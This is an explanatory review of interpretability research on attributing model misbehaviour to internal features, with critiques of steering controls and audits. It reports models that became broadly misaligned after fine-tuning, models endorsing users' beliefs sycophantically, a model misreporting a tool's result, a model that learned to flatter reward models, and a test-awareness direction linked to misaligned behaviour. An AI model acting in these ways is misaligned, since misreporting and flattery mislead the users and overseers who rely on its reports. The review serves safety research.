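Researchers at OpenAI had earlier compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked out the features whose activity differed most, and tested only those. Testing a feature meant sampling and grading many completions, which would take too much computation for a whole dictionary. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also starts from changes in activity, measured on 44 prompts, because even its smallest dictionaries have more than 60,000 features. But a feature can become more active without causing the behaviour, and the comparison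 needs two closely related models, while attribution needs only one.

### Scoring two million features

Dupre la Tour and Mossing start with prompts that sometimes lead to bad completions and sometimes to good ones, and sample one of each. For a given completion, the score of feature i at token t of the prompt is

score = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the completion's loss. The loss is lower for a more probable completion. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the activation along dᵢ returned to its average. The researchers average the score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, average over all the pairs, and keep the 100 features with the highest results.

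Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. Subtracting the two scores therefore gives exactly the score for the bad completion's loss minus the good one's, a measure that works like the logit difference.

Averaging over tokens makes a feature that contributes at a single token score one-tenth as high on a prompt ten times as long, even if its total effect is the same.

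These scores can rank features, but the sum of the top 100, for example, doesn't estimate those features' combined effect. In the previous arithmetic for autoencoders, each feature's score used its own activation, so the features divided up one total. Dupre la Tour and Mossing simplify this by ignoring the encoder and projecting the whole activation onto each feature's direction. Two features with the same direction then each get the full score, although removing both has no more effect than removing one. If two million directions were spread evenly over an activation of 10,000 numbers, their scores would add up to 200 times the estimate for the whole activation.

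An average baseline is useful here because misbehaviour can come from a feature being less active than usual. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at features that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and found several, related to helpful assistants, that were causally linked to good behaviour. Suppose such a feature averages 2 but is now at 0, and each unit lowers the log-probability of the bad completion relative to the good one by 1. Its score is (0 − 2) × (−1) = 2, whereas with a baseline of zero it would be 0. However, OpenAI selected these features by their change in activity, so the study doesn't test whether attribution would have found them.

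### Two cases and one shared feature

In the first case, the model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing scored 35 pairs of completions. At least nine of the top fifteen features had directions close to those of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". In the second case, which used 148 pairs, the model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

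They then tested each of the 100 features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. They subtracted features from the misaligned model and added them to a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both models, more of the 100 features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than of the 100 chosen by difference in activation, and the average change was larger. Because the completions were new, a feature that scored highly only by chance in the 35 pairs would probably have failed this test.

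The same feature ranked first on the attribution list in both cases. Adding it to the well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Its direction is close to those of words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political argument. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

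GPT-5 described the text this feature produces as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. A grader would probably mark such text as misaligned regardless of what caused the original bad answers. It would help to know whether the steered completions resemble the original ones, and whether subtracting the feature removes the same kinds of misbehaviour that adding it creates.

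### Why steering doesn't measure a contribution

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not that it contributed to the original answers. Suppose the preference for the bad completion is 2u + 3v, where u and v are the activations of two features whose averages are 0. In the misaligned model, u is 2 and v is 0, so attribution correctly assigns 4 to u and nothing to v. But v looks like the more important cause under steering, because adding 2 to each feature in a well-behaved model raises the preference by 4 for u and 6 for v, and subtracting 2 from each in the misaligned model lowers it by the same amounts.

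Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly say that gradients are best for finding features that could cause a completion, and attribution for finding those that did. By that reasoning, ranking features by gradient alone should do well in a steering test. The attribution score multiplies the gradient by how far the feature's activation is from its average, so attribution may have outperformed activation difference mostly because of the gradient. Comparing attribution with a gradient-only ranking would show whether the second factor adds anything.

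A more direct test is to set one feature's projection to its average, as the formula describes, and rerun both completions of 35 pairs. This takes 70 runs per feature, or 7,000 for the whole list. It would measure how much each feature contributed to the original preference and show where the first-order estimate fails.

Steering experiments also need a demanding comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing show the typical range of effects for random features. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined what such controls can establish, using a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They built this direction from the average difference in activations between paired examples and compared it with 960 others, scaling each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount.

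The intended direction changed the measure of behaviour by 4.23. None of 320 completely random directions had as large an effect, and 95% of them had effects below 2.35. Another 320 directions came from the same paired examples as the intended direction, with the sign of each difference flipped at random. Of these, 95% had effects below 4.12, and four had larger effects than the intended direction. All four pointed in much the same direction as the intended one, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Across all 320 sign-flipped directions, the rank correlation between similarity to the intended direction and effect was 0.94.

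In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, so it is a weak control. The results also suggest that a learned feature can steer a model just because it overlaps with another feature that matters. Twenty features on a top-100 list that successfully steer the model may share one cause, and adding up their steering effects would count that cause twenty times.

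The strength of steering can also affect the result. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, strongly amplifying features associated with unsafe actions suppressed those actions. The suggested reason is that the features also represent the action as bad, which triggers a refusal. An experimenter who tried only a high strength could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature did not contribute to a bad action, or that it prevented the action.

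None of these tests shows how much of the behaviour the 100 features account for together, or how much the many weak features below the cut-off do. The list includes only one feature in every 20,000, and the steering tests took its members one at a time. Ablating all the other features wouldn't separate the two groups, because the two million directions overlap with the top 100. An experimenter could instead split each activation into the part that the 100 directions can represent and the part at right angles to all of them. Replacing each part with its average, in separate runs, would show how much of the preference for bad completions depends on it.

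### Failures on standard benchmarks

Studies of selected cases rarely show how often attribution helps. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) started from 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and reported how many could be analysed.

Tan and colleagues measure the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better one. The AttnLRP method uses modified gradients to pass this difference back through the layers, giving a relevance score to every number in every hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and token). They add up the scores within each hidden state, so each token has one total per layer. The totals for the input make a heatmap, and those for later layers become the nodes of an attribution graph.

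To qualify, a failure needed an identifiable first wrong token and an alternative that put the model back on a correct course when substituted. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. The table gives the share of failures that qualified and the share that Tan and colleagues dropped because they found no suitable alternative token.

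| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Qualified | No suitable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

About 196 failures (21%) qualified. The published reasons for exclusion don't quite match these rates; on IFEval, for example, they would leave only 13.5%. The method mainly covers failures that changing one token can repair. Most errors that build up over many steps are excluded before scoring.

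For most of the qualifying failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone was enough to suggest an explanation. The most common pattern was a low score for a relevant instruction. In one example, a user asked for an itinerary without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against the comma in this model, although it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

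On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Tan and colleagues think explaining such errors requires scores for individual neurons. A single total for each hidden state can hide the calculation, because positive and negative scores cancel.

Of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap did not usefully explain 23. For these, the graphs divide the final token's score into contributions from the text's first token, contributions from other tokens, and a remainder called self bias. Excluding the first token's contribution, self bias made up about 73% of the score in early layers and half in later ones. But self bias also includes whatever the final position had collected from other tokens in earlier layers, so a large self bias isn't good evidence that the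 model ignored the prompt.

Readers also differ on what counts as an explanation. Two annotators sorted failures by whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained them. At first they agreed on 71% of cases for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases.

Tan and colleagues tested the scores on 60 randomly chosen failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. AttnLRP succeeded in every case and gradients in 97%. The scores therefore identify influential tokens, but the test doesn't require the model to give the right answer after masking, and Tan and colleagues report no comparison with masking random tokens.

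Successful masking is not an explanation either. Masking worked on all 60 cases, but if they were like the 57, the heatmap would not have been useful for explaining about 24 of them.

Total scores for these failures were more negative in larger models, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of this result follows from how the scores are calculated. They are shares of the logit difference, although AttnLRP doesn't preserve totals exactly, so a model that prefers the right token will tend to have a negative total however it reached that preference. The scores for the instruction alone are more informative. They were not negative in the smallest model but were clearly negative in the larger ones.

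### System cards and audits

Developers now use attribution in safety assessments before releasing a model, but the checks they report don't always test the parts that attribution identified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes steering experiments with random vectors as controls. Suppressing one vector related to the model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, while the random vectors had much smaller effects. Attribution had not selected that vector, so the experiment did not test the accuracy of attribution scores.

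The card uses attribution graphs in two other investigations but reports no intervention in either. In one, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception had suggested that the model might be lying deliberately. The graph suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and had copied that answer. Anthropic could test this by suppressing the feature for the earlier answer and checking whether the model then reports 492.

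A case report that includes an intervention can show that attribution led to a part of the model that affects the behaviour. But it can't show how often attribution succeeds unless the investigators also report their failed attempts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe two behaviours and don't say whether they tried others. Even a complete record of attempts wouldn't show how many causes attribution missed, because nobody has a full list of what makes these models misbehave.

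Audits of models with a planted cause partly solve this problem. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes a benchmark in which AI agents had to find why a model had learned to flatter reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. Agents with sparse autoencoders failed when they had no access to the training data, while agents with a tool that describes activations in words succeeded. The benchmark tests whether an agent can name the cause, but to test summed attribution scores, investigators would also have to remove the planted behaviour's internal causes together and compare the effect with the predicted total.
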